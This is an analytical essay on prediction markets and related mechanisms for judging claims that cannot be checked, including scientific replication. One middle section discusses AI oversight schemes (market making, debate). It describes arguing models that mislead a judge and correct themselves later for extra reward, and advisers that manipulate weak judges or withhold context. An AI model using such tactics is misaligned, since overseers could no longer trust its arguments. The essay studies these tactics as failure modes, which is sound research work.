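A flaw-finder has a better chance of being rewarded if the people she is compared with can learn from her. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market designed to make this possible. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what she knows, and makes one forecast. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability α of ending. When it ends, it pays most of the other traders as if the last trader's forecast, r, were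 the truth.

The score for a forecast q is r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of the cross-entropy between r and q. For a given r, it is highest when q equals r. As in the LMSR, the operator pays each trader for how much she improves on the previous forecast, q₀:

payment = b [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The operator can also run this as a market in contracts, using the LMSR's usual cost function. The only difference is that if the last forecast is 30%, each Yes contract pays 30 cents instead of $1 or nothing.

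The last k traders receive a flat fee. Without this rule, someone near the end could gain by misleading the few traders who came after her. Because the ending is random, nobody knows in advance that she will get the flat fee. To have an average of T traders whose pay depends on their forecasts, the operator sets α to 1/(T + k).

In the bug example, four papers in five are sound, so the market opens at 80%. The first reader finds a bug and lowers the forecast to 28.6%, her true belief. Later readers know that only someone who had found a bug would give that number, so they start from 28.6% even if they can't find the bug. A second reader who finds nothing raises the forecast only to 30.6%. Later readers might keep raising it, or one might find the bug and push it close to zero, but the first reader expects it to end at 28.6% on average. With b = 100, she expects to earn $61.5 for reporting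 honestly, while hiding the bug would probably lose her a little money.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest and enough traders come after her. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know that this is true of one another.
- They all start with the same beliefs about the claim and about what evidence each trader might have.
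- Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what an earlier trader must have seen.
- Once we know whether the claim holds, one trader's evidence says nothing more about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is worth at least something, and no single piece is overwhelming.

The first four are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets, and the last is new. But the proof also requires enough later traders, and this condition can be hard to meet.

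### How many readers does it take to expose a lie?

Later readers may also believe a trader who lies. Suppose the first reader finds no bug. Her honest forecast is then 81.5%, and she expects to earn 7 cents by reporting it. If she reports 28.6% instead, the next readers will think she found a bug. Most of them will find nothing and raise the forecast a little, but if the last trader comes only five places after her, she expects to earn $46 from the lie.

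The lie becomes less effective as more people read the paper. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if k readers follow her, the gap between her true belief and the final forecast she should expect is at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest chance of any piece of evidence appearing, which is 1% in the example. The quantity 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks for sound and unsound claims, and would be 1 if reading the paper were useless. In the example it is 0.976, so each extra reader reduces the limit by only 2.4%.

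For the first reader in the example, lying stops being profitable once 22 readers come after her. The general theorem, which is deliberately cautious, would require 466. It would require only six if each reader judged any claim correctly 80% of the time. The design therefore works best on claims that most readers can already judge and needs the most readers when flaws are hard to find.

If k is 22 and the operator wants an average of 20 traders whose pay depends on their forecasts, each paper will need 42 readers on average. At three hours each and $50 an hour, they would cost $6,300 per paper. The replications in Holzmeister and colleagues' trial cost about $1,000 each before researchers' pay, so replicating a claim could cost less than paying the readers. AI readers would be much cheaper, but they may all miss the same errors.

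### Which objections survive?

Traders might simply repeat the opening price. The market's payment rule partly discourages this, because a trader who doesn't change the forecast earns nothing. Simple peer prediction pays readers more when they all give the same answer, but in this market they would earn less that way than if they were honest. Repeating the price is still an equilibrium, however. If everyone else stays at 80%, an honest reader who lowers the forecast to 28.6% loses $57 when the next trader moves it back. She may then decide that reading the paper isn't worth the effort.

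Traders could also agree on a false answer in advance. If they all report 1%, the first one earns $154 without reading the paper and can share it with the rest. Scoring each trader against someone a fixed number of places later would be even easier to exploit, because traders could alternate between 0% and 100% and, in theory, earn an unlimited amount. Using the last forecast to score everyone prevents this and limits the operator's loss, but it doesn't stop a group from collecting the $154.

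The proof also assumes that gathering evidence takes no effort, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort to future work. Some encouraging evidence comes from peer betting, a related scheme in which people bet on what others will report. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2025) in which participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra unpaid tasks to get more clues. Those who bet on one another's reports did more of these tasks than those who received a flat fee, but fewer than those who bet on the actual answer.

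A more serious problem is that later traders may not understand why someone changed the forecast. A drop from 80% to 28.6% could come from a reader who found a bug, dislikes the method, or made a typing error. The theory rules out this confusion by assuming that everyone knows what evidence the others might have. Suppose the reader who found the bug thinks there is an even chance that later traders will ignore her and return to 80%. She then expects the final forecast to be about 54% on average, so she should report 54%, even though she thinks the claim has only a 28.6% chance of being sound.

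If the trader can point to the faulty line of code after she trades, later readers can check it themselves, and this objection mostly disappears. It still applies when her evidence is a judgement she can't easily demonstrate, such as a feeling that the result resembles others that later failed. Letting traders submit evidence would help, but somebody might then have to judge it.

Mistakes that all the traders share are harder to deal with. In the example, 25 readers in a row who find nothing would raise the price from 80% to about 98%. But if the bug is one that none of them could have found, their reading provides no evidence and the chance that the paper is sound is still 80%. The traders wouldn't lose money on their mistake, since the last forecast contains it too. The assumption of independent evidence rules out shared mistakes in theory, but in practice only a check from outside the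 market can detect them. Surrogate scoring has the same weakness, because a mistake shared by everyone looks like agreement.

Lehmann objects more broadly to an earlier design, proposed by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij in 2020, which also ends at random and pays the closing price. He calls that market a bubble because the contract has no underlying value. The only reason he sees to expect the price to be accurate is that traders may report what they believe, since people generally prefer to be honest.

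Srinivasan and colleagues' proof partly addresses this. If later traders are honest, their forecasts contain information about the claim, so an earlier trader has good reason to predict the truth. But this shows only that honesty can last once it is established. The flat fee gives the last traders no reason to prolong a bubble, but they don't know they are the last, so they may forecast whatever they think the next trader will say.

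Experiments haven't settled the question. Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, trading with play money. His self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but very few participants passed the comprehension check, so most may not have realised the two markets worked differently. An earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012), with 78 participants, found three self-resolving designs slightly less accurate than an ordinary market, and none of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Both experiments came before Srinivasan and colleagues' design.

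One of the early replication markets also reportedly settled itself. According to Lehmann, the Many Labs 2 replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and none of the psychologists objected. Other accounts don't confirm this. *Predicting replicability* describes the contracts in all four early markets as paying on the replication result, though that may only be the rule traders originally agreed to. The chapter summary in Forsell's *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics* (2016) discusses the final prices but gives no replication results, which is consistent with a delay but doesn't show how traders were paid. Even if the story is true, it would be weak evidence about self-resolving markets, as Lehmann notes, because the traders thought they were betting on real replications.

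The most reliable way to prevent a bubble is to end the market with k readers whom the operator trusts to be honest. If everyone knows these readers are coming, the traders just before them should forecast honestly, and so should the traders before those. But in the bug example this would take 22 trusted readers per paper, and an operator who had them could ask for their opinions directly instead of running a market.

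## Settling bets by a judge or by submitted evidence

Trusted readers cost much less if they rule only once, after trading has ended. In Hanson's original plan, whoever writes a contract signs up a judging organisation in advance, and the judges may wait decades to rule. For instance, an official body of geologists might have judged a bet on Wegener's theory a century later. By then the right answer is often obvious, which leaves little room for bias or bribery. The verdict can be a percentage, so if the judges rule 70% in favour of a claim, each $1 contract pays 70 cents.

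Hanson hoped that most bets would never reach a judge. The judge's fee comes out of the contracts people still hold on judging day, so traders have a reason to "settle out of court" by selling first. If the fee is too large a share of the stakes, the bank gambles the stakes. Suppose traders have staked $10, the judge charges $5, and the rules cap the fee at 10% of the stakes. The bank bets the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, every contract is worth five times as much and the fee is within the limit. If it loses, the contracts are worthless and no judging is needed.

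This works like a random audit with multiplied payments and has the same weakness. If traders have staked $1,000 on a claim and a panel costs $50,000, the chance of a ruling is only one in 500, and few people want to bet on those terms.

Hanson also wanted the judges to have a financial stake in their verdict. In a second market, traders would bet on whether a later, independent panel would uphold it. The organisers would spend a sum tied to the original fee on contracts that pay out if the panel does, and give them to the judges.

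### The cost of waiting

Suppose a panel will rule on a claim in 30 years, and a contract that pays a fixed $1 if the claim wins trades at 50 cents. A trader who thinks the claim has an 80% chance of winning expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that is worth only 18.5 cents to her today, so she won't buy, even though she thinks the claim's chance of winning is far higher than the 50% implied by the price.

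Hanson's remedy was to hold the stakes in shares, so that a winning contract pays, for example, one unit of a worldwide stock fund. The trader then still earns the normal return on her money. But the 60% she expects to gain from knowing better comes to only about 1.6% a year over 30 years.

A trader can still sell early if others come to agree with her. Hanson estimated that the price of a contract on a ten-year question would move by about 1.5% a day, much like a share price, which should be enough to attract short-term traders. But this assumes that relevant news keeps arriving. If nobody studies an AI-written claim again, its price is unlikely to move much until the panel meets, and by then the developer will have replaced the system many times.

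### Forecasting what a person will finally believe

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a way to get the verdict sooner. A person hears the arguments now, and a language model learns to predict what she will conclude. His aim was to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

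1. A forecasting model gives the probability that the person will say yes at the end.
2. An arguing model writes whatever will shift that forecast the most, in either direction.
3. The forecasting model reads the argument and gives a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops moving.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives her own probability. The trainers score every forecast against it, and reward the arguing model for the size of each shift.

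The trainers then discard the arguing model and keep the forecaster. If training has worked, the forecaster can predict what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make the arguments.

Hubinger got the idea by imagining a trader who can influence the event she is betting on. If a contract costs 50 cents and she can raise the chance of Yes to 80%, she should buy Yes and then raise it. The further she can move the chance from the current price, the more she makes. If the price is stable, no trader can profit by influencing the event further. In his scheme, the event is the person's opinion, and traders influence it with arguments. The scheme resembles a self-resolving market, except that the final opinion belongs to a person the trainers chose.

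Suppose the forecaster starts at 80% on whether a paper's claim is sound. The arguing model points out a bug, and the forecast falls to 30%. It then argues that the bug affects only an appendix, and the forecast recovers to 75%. Finally, it shows that the main result disappears once the bug is fixed, and the forecast drops to 10% and stays there. The model earns 160 points for these three shifts, but would have earned only 70 by going straight to the decisive argument.

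An arguing model that plans ahead can therefore gain by misleading first and correcting itself later. Hubinger's scheme needs the model to be "myopic", meaning that it optimizes only for the next shift. He suggested using the forecaster to help people check for myopia, but admitted in the comments that nobody knew whether such checks would work. A well-trained forecaster would also help, because it would predict that the appendix argument will fail, so the argument would barely change its forecast.

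To catch outright lies, Hubinger would attach a saved copy of the arguing model to each argument. At the next step, the arguing model could question that copy or inspect its inner workings, and earn a large reward for exposing a lie.

### A trial with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models from three families, without any training or human judge. The same model played both forecaster and trader. The forecaster gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or once the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

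The questions came from five sets with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples covers everyday dilemmas from an advice forum, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge, and two parts of the ETHICS collection cover everyday morality and fairness. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of the model's own first answer.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, everyday | ETHICS, fairness |
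|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, by as much as 20 points, and fell in the other 22. But gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy in eight of their ten tests.

The baseline is weak because a model that reconsiders its answer several times might improve without any trader. A fairer comparison would have let the forecaster reconsider its answer the same number of times on its own.

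The trial also provides little evidence about dishonest traders. The trader had instructions not to make anything up, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith. When the first forecast was confident and correct, the trader could move it only by arguing for the wrong answer. The models therefore faced some misleading arguments, but not from a trader that had learned from experience which falsehoods work.

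### How debate differs

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers before a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. In market making, the arguing model is not committed to one answer. Hubinger expected market making to give a better picture of what a person would believe on reflection, because the person would hear every persuasive argument, while a debate covers only the two positions the debaters chose.

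One commenter on Hubinger's post replied that debate can handle much longer chains of reasoning than market making can. Suppose the question is the sum of about 1,000 numbers, and the judge can only check the sum of two. In a debate, one model states the total and the sum of each half. Its opponent says which half is wrong, and they split that half in turn. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single pair, which the judge can add. In market making, the person has to be convinced of the whole answer, which would take nearly 1,000 steps.

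Debate could matter a lot for AI-made research because it might reduce a dispute to one line of one log, so that nobody has to read the logs of several hundred experiments.

Hubinger answered that the arguments could cite the forecaster's own answers to smaller sums. If the forecaster gives 2,000 and 3,000 for the two halves, the person only needs to check that they add up to 5,000. The commenter objected that such citations can be circular. A model could justify the false claim "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and justify that by citing the first. Hubinger thought a person could in theory insist that every question rest on simpler ones, but it is hard to identify the simpler questions when the dispute is about, say, whether an experiment had a suitable control group.

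Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but that debate produced larger improvements in some of their tests. Accuracy may be the wrong basis for comparison. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything she hears will be quite accurate as long as the models mostly tell the truth, as current ones do, but she would offer no protection against a model that lied.

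Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. In a small test on 100 school maths problems, a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) judged stronger ones, some of which had a calculator. The advantage of arguing for the truth was largest in debate, and it grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Giving the judge a single argument from one side was no better than letting it decide alone. Letting the judge question a one-sided adviser was worse than either, apparently because the adviser could manipulate the judge. They list market making as a rival method but didn't test it.

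### When the judge believes something false

Debate and market making both reward whatever persuades the judge. Suppose a claim is sound, and the judge would put it at 90% after hearing the good arguments, but a clever, false statistical objection that she can't see through would lower her to 20%. In a debate, the model that uses the objection wins. In market making, the objection earns the arguing model 70 points, and a well-trained forecaster will predict 20% from the start, which is accurate because the forecast is of what she will end up believing. Hubinger conceded that this could happen and hoped cross-examination would make it less common.

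Both methods recover if somebody can refute the objection in terms the person understands. Both also reward the refutation, since it would win the debate or move the forecast back up, but the reward may be less than the cost of producing it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, examine this in an extension of market making to decisions of any kind. They first show why a person shouldn't pay for information as soon as she has heard it. In their example, she thinks an event has a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but the claim and some missing context together raise it to only 20%. Judged by her beliefs after hearing the information, her expected logarithmic score improves by 0.31 if she hears only the claim and by 0.04 if she hears both, so a seller who knows both will keep the context to himself.

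In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's mechanism, a series of AI models offer information in turn to a decision-maker, who pays them after hearing everything. Each model earns however much she then thinks its information improved her decision, minus the cost of producing it. They conclude that in equilibrium the first model gives the most useful-looking information that nobody can profitably refute, and the other models stay silent.

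That information may not be the truth. In their second example, a fact points to the right choice, a cheap counter-argument makes that choice look wrong, and rebutting the counter-argument costs 100 times what the right choice is worth. The first model predicts the counter-argument, so it never mentions the fact. Research disputes are often like this, since anyone can suggest in a sentence that a result comes from contaminated data, but disproving it may take a complete retraining run.

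### Paying for evidence

A market could also pay traders for evidence and rely less on persuasion. Hossain and colleagues call their version an evidence market, in which traders can bet, submit evidence, or do both. The market can settle on an outside event or on the submitted evidence.

Their main example is a contest between language models. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, an article by Gensyn, where two of Hossain's co-authors work, describes a market on which of two models is better at reviewing legal contracts. A lawyer who never bets submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right, and the market pays her for it. Anyone can then use the collected clauses as a test.

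If no outside event will settle the question, the market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. A random draw then picks the winning answer. The chance of answer i is

e^(θᵢ/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ) + …)

where θᵢ is the share of the evidence that supports answer i, and the operator chooses τ, called the temperature. A low τ makes the best-supported answer almost certain to win, while a high τ makes all the answers about equally likely.

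The draw protects the market against people who hide evidence. Hossain and colleagues proved that if a trader holds m pieces of evidence and withholds some of them, the resulting changes in the probabilities of all the answers add up to at most m/(τK). The table applies this bound to a yes-or-no question with K = 100 and a trader who holds ten pieces.

| τ | Chance of "yes" if 70% of evidence supports it | Chance of "yes" if all of it does | Most she can change it by hiding evidence |
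|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99% | 50 points |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 5 points |
| 10 | 51% | 52% | 0.5 points |

The setting that prevents manipulation also makes the result close to a coin toss. With τ at 1, well-informed traders would never take the price above 73%, even if every piece of evidence favoured the claim, so nobody should read the price as the probability that the claim is sound. Gensyn therefore uses the draw only to pay people and bases the verdict on the evidence. That works well for comparing models, because the collected questions are themselves the test. It works less well for deciding whether a finding replicates because, as Gensyn admits, someone must still reach a yes or no answer from the collected studies.

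To pay for evidence, the market uses an LMSR whose b falls as the evidence improves. Suppose a contribution lowers b from b₀ to b₁, and the contributor moves the probability of the answer that eventually wins from q₀ to q. She receives

b₁ ln q − b₀ ln q₀

If a contributor's evidence lowers b from 100 to 90 while the price is 50%, and she leaves the price alone, she earns $6.93 whichever answer wins. If the price is 95% and she agrees with it, the same contribution earns her about $2 on average. The market therefore pays most for evidence when traders are least certain, and a contributor who doesn't bet can't lose money.

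In the version that sells contracts, lowering b can move the price in the wrong direction. If buyers have raised the price from 50% to 80% with b at 100, lowering b to 90 raises it to 82%, even if the new evidence counts against the claim. The price is then wrong until somebody sells.

### What the proofs leave out

If an outside event settles the market, a trader does best by reporting what she believes and submitting all her evidence. If the submitted evidence settles it, she may gain by withholding some, but the operator can make that gain as small as it likes by raising τ. The operator's maximum loss is the same as in an ordinary LMSR that opens at even odds.

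These proofs assume that traders already have their evidence and that it cost them nothing. A contributor would not run a $1,000 replication to earn $6.93. The proofs also assume that nobody fakes evidence and that each piece plainly supports or refutes each answer.

The draw counts every piece of evidence equally, so nine replications with 20 participants each would outweigh one opposing replication with 20,000. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of a piece by dividing the number of answers it refutes by the number it supports. In a comparison of four language models, a question that only one gets right scores 3, and a question they all get right scores 0. But on a yes-or-no claim, any study that supports one answer and refutes the other scores 1, however large or careful it is. An operator could choose a better measure, but under the published rules, quality affects only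 what contributors earn, not how much their evidence counts in the draw.

### An AI judge with staked disputes

Someone also has to reject evidence that is irrelevant, false or duplicate. Other traders can't do this impartially, because they may have bets on the result. Hossain and colleagues give the job to a leading language model, which accepts or rejects each piece and explains why.

Anyone who disagrees with the decision then has a limited time to object. Objectors each bid a stake for the right to challenge it, and the highest bidder writes a counter-argument. The same AI judge then reviews the case again. If it reverses the decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

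The stake discourages frivolous challenges, but it doesn't make the judge harder to fool. A challenger expects to make money whenever she thinks she can persuade the judge, whether or not she is right. Nobody is assigned to answer her, so a challenge resembles the single one-sided argument in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' test more than a debate. The judge does, however, have the original evidence and its own earlier reasons. Letting an opponent reply would be an easy improvement. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure, and expect it to make fewer mistakes as models improve.

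When an outside event will settle the market, they suggest paying for evidence according to how far it shifts the AI judge's forecast. Mistakes then affect only the payments, because the evidence doesn't decide the winner. But this payment rule is close to the reward that Hubinger gives his arguing model, and it has a similar flaw. It adds up every shift, so a misleading piece of evidence and a later correction both count as improvements, even if the forecast ends up where it started.

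Evidence markets are still theoretical. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Gensyn reports a trial, and according to the paper, making the checks robust enough for real money is a substantial problem.

### Contracts that never settle

Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, would do without a verdict. He objects that Hanson's panels depend on scientists reaching a trustworthy consensus, which is difficult in young fields like AI safety. He proposes two kinds of market. One trades perpetual contracts, which never settle, on broad ideas such as "LLMs generalize out of distribution" (language models can handle problems unlike those in their training). The other covers single experiments and settles on their results.

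A scientist who opens an experiment market may trade on her own result before anyone else knows it. In return, she must commit in advance to putting her profit into options on the perpetual contract. If the result supports the idea, she gets calls, which gain value when the contract's price rises; otherwise she gets puts, which gain value when it falls. A dealer who sells her calls will usually buy some of the perpetual contract as a hedge, which pushes its price up. Klett concludes that the price will follow the results traders expect from future experiments.

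The plan gives a researcher who runs an experiment good reason to be careful, because her options will be worth little if later experiments contradict her results. An unknown researcher whose experiment market attracts no money can still buy or sell the perpetual contract directly. Klett also argues that outsiders couldn't make easy money from pointless experiments, because traders would put money only into markets on experiments that matter to the idea.

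It is much less clear what would hold the price at any particular level. Perpetual contracts are common on cryptocurrency exchanges, where regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's, but a scientific idea has no such price for a contract to follow.

Future experiments don't seem to provide one either. Suppose traders rightly give an experiment an 80% chance of supporting the idea, and the scientist can buy 100 Yes contracts at 80 cents or 100 No contracts at 20 cents. If the result supports the idea, she makes $20 and spends it on calls. If it doesn't, she makes $80 and spends it on puts. She therefore spends an average of $16 on each, so the expected effects on the price cancel out, even though everyone expects the experiment to succeed. A trader who thinks the true chance is 95% could buy the perpetual contract in the hope that its price will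 be pushed up, but she would do better to bet on the experiment, because that bet pays out on the result itself.

Surprising results would still move the price, but the rules don't determine whether it should have started at 30% or 70%. The movement might not last, because the dealer no longer needs his holding once the scientist cashes in her options. Traders could agree to treat the price as a probability, which might work as long as each expected the others to keep doing so. Lehmann's complaint that a self-resolving market is a bubble seems to apply more strongly here, because those markets end and this one doesn't.

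Giving each perpetual contract a small chance every year of going before a panel like Hanson's could anchor its price. At 2% a year, the average wait would be 50 years, and traders would again have to be paid for locking up their money.

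## How well AI traders predict which claims hold up

Traders have to study each claim before betting on it, and people are slow and expensive. AI traders could bet on every paper that an AI research system writes, at very little cost, so thin trading would no longer be a problem. But the market's prices would be useful only if these traders could tell sound claims from unsound ones. In most tests of predicting replication results, AI systems have done little better than chance, even though the best ones now forecast world events about as well as the best people.

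### Traders that stand for past replications

Programs could predict replications to some extent before anyone used language models to do it. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on the results of four large replication projects. The models correctly predicted 70% of the results held out of training, with an AUC of 0.77, which is about as accurate as the markets in which researchers trade.

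A team at Pennsylvania State University built a synthetic market on a similar idea and described it in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022). Software reduces each paper to 41 features, such as its p-values, sample size, number of authors and citation count. Each trader, or agent, represents one past replication and always bets on that replication's result. For example, if a study with 60 participants and a p-value of 0.04 failed to replicate, its agent buys "will not replicate" contracts on any new paper with similar enough features. The current price determines how similar they must be. An LMSR adjusts the price after each purchase, and the closing price of the "will replicate" contract is the market's forecast.

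The team trained the agents by running markets on papers that someone had already tried to replicate. An evolutionary algorithm then deleted the agents that lost money and made altered copies of those that made a profit. Unlike in most markets, anyone who wants to know why a paper got a low price can at least look up which agents traded on it, and so which past failures it resembles.

In an early test on 192 papers from five replication projects, the market scored only 68 papers and predicted 89% of those correctly. It didn't score the other 124 because agents don't trade on a paper unlike any in their training. If coin tosses had decided those 124, overall accuracy would have been about 64%. The test papers also came from the same projects as the training papers, so the agents weren't tested on claims from a new source.

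SCORE was a harder test for the Penn State market. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the market and two other automated systems. All three matched the general spread of human experts' judgements modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. One likely reason is that the developers had few replication results to work with, so they built the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim, and even perfect predictions would have repeated the experts' mistakes.

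### Adding people to the market

People can notice things about a paper that a list of 41 features leaves out, so the Penn State team also tried a hybrid market, in which people and agents trade together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, released in May 2026, describes the April 2023 trials. This time the agents learned from 402 past replications. The test used 30 other SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose replication results nobody had yet published.

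The 97 participating researchers each had $25 to bet in every market. Each agent had $500, enough to keep it trading for the full 12 hours. People and agents could buy only one contract at a time, and each second the software processed the agents' orders before the people's. The team adjusted the LMSR and the number of agents that could trade at once so that neither people nor agents would dominate the trading. For three of the fields, the team also ran markets without agents. The table shows the average gap between the closing price and the outcome.

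| Field | Claims that replicated | Synthetic market | Hybrid market | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 3 of 5 | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 3 of 5 | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
| Psychology | 2 of 5 | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
| Marketing | 3 of 5 | 0.430 | 0.490 | not run |
| Political science | 3 of 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | not run |
| Education | 3 of 5 | 0.458 | 0.488 | not run |

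The hybrid market had the lowest error in three of the six fields, but the prices on individual claims are much less encouraging. The synthetic market closed between 61% and 76% on every claim, so it predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. The hybrid market reversed five of those predictions, two correctly and three wrongly, so it was right about 16 claims.

Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. The synthetic market scored 0.249 and the hybrid market 0.246, while always quoting the base rate of 57% would also have scored 0.246. The prices ranked the claims slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.62 for the synthetic market and 0.65 for the hybrid market, but with 30 claims, neither AUC is clearly better than guessing.

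The agents had their largest error in psychology, which supplied 252 of the 402 training studies, because fewer of the psychology claims happened to replicate, not because the agents were especially bad at judging them. The synthetic market's price stayed near 67%. A constant price of 67% gives an average error of about 0.47 when three in five claims replicate and 0.53 when two in five do.

In several places the paper's text doesn't match its tables:

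- According to the text, people trading alone did best in economics, but the hybrid market's error was slightly lower.
- The conclusion is that hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives. They did worse than the synthetic market in two fields, and much worse than people alone in psychology.
- One sociology claim closed at 23% in the people-only market, but the table lists the market's verdict as "replicated". If the correct price was 77%, the people-only error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, and the hybrid market's large advantage there almost vanishes.
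- The attendance figures for the six events add up to 214. Presumably many of the 97 researchers joined several events, or the figures include people who never traded.

Taking the prices as printed, people trading alone correctly predicted the outcomes of 9 of the 15 claims in those three fields, the synthetic market 8 and the hybrid market 7. In a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) object that the paper gives no measure of uncertainty for any of these comparisons. They also point out that beating a market that never predicts failure is weak evidence that adding people helps.

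The trial is too small to show that hybrid markets don't work. Getting 16 of 30 right is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to 70%. The agents also couldn't read text and instead compared numbers such as citation counts, whereas a current language model can check whether a paper's design supports its conclusion.

### Three rounds of a public challenge

In 2025, the Center for Open Science began a public competition to test newer methods. Teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method. They received the wording of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). They also received hundreds of past replication results as training data. For each new claim, teams had to estimate the probability that it would replicate.

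| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points (78% against 33%) | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

About half the claims replicated in each round, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored almost exactly 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. That makes 0.25 a fair benchmark. In the first round, every team beat a set of random numbers but lost to a constant forecast of 50%. Their programs' forecasts were confident without any basis, since a forecaster who knows nothing loses points by straying from 50%.

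*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. SCORE's human forecasters had a median AUC of 0.76, though on different claims. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, automated forecasts still need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of evaluating research.

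Between the first two rounds, the organisers released the results for the first 132 claims. Those claims and the ones in round two came from SCORE. The third round used claims from a project on health behaviour, and the Brier scores of almost half the teams rose back above 0.25. This may be partly because the teams had got used to a replication rate of about 55%. If otherwise calibrated forecasts are 10 percentage points too high on every claim, the Brier score rises by 0.01, enough to move a team from 0.245 to 0.255. The round had only 41 claims, so chance may also explain some of the worse scores.

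This pattern suggests that programs forecast best when they can learn from recent results on the same kind of claim, though it isn't conclusive because seven of the teams in the second round were new. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a test that supports the same conclusion, in which a small language model picked which of two research ideas would work better. Training on past outcomes raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%, above that of much larger models. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so the untrained model had probably misunderstood the task, and some of the gain may come from learning how to answer. Still, 77% is a good result. For an AI research system, the equivalent training data would be audits of its own earlier papers, which is another reason to pay for some audits.

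Even these rough forecasts could make audits more productive. In the second round, 45% of all claims failed to replicate, compared with 67% of those in the bottom-rated fifth. If each replication costs $1,000, a funder would spend about $2,200 per failure found by checking claims at random, but about $1,500 by checking only the bottom-rated fifth. Neither figure includes the much smaller cost of running the forecasting program. The forecasts would make poor warning labels, however, because the highest-scoring claims in the third round replicated much less often than their scores implied.

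### Five opinions from one model

All those claims came from papers by people. In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi tested forecasts on 35 claims from an AI research system. The claims came from three runs in April 2026, in which the system had studied methods for automating science. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, each read every claim and its evidence and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Takagi assigned each copy a different character: a sceptic, an optimist, a methodologist, an expert in the field, and a forecaster who started from a 60% base rate and adjusted it. The exercise cost less than 50 cents.

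On the 17 claims with a usable answer, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.177. Takagi calls this substantially better than the chance score of 0.25.

Takagi's setup wasn't really a market, because nobody traded or stood to lose anything. Takagi averaged the five characters' probabilities, so the sceptic had the same weight as the others despite scoring worst, at 0.289 (lower is better). The character that began with the base rate did best, at 0.145. Takagi also writes that all five characters beat 0.25, but the sceptic did not.

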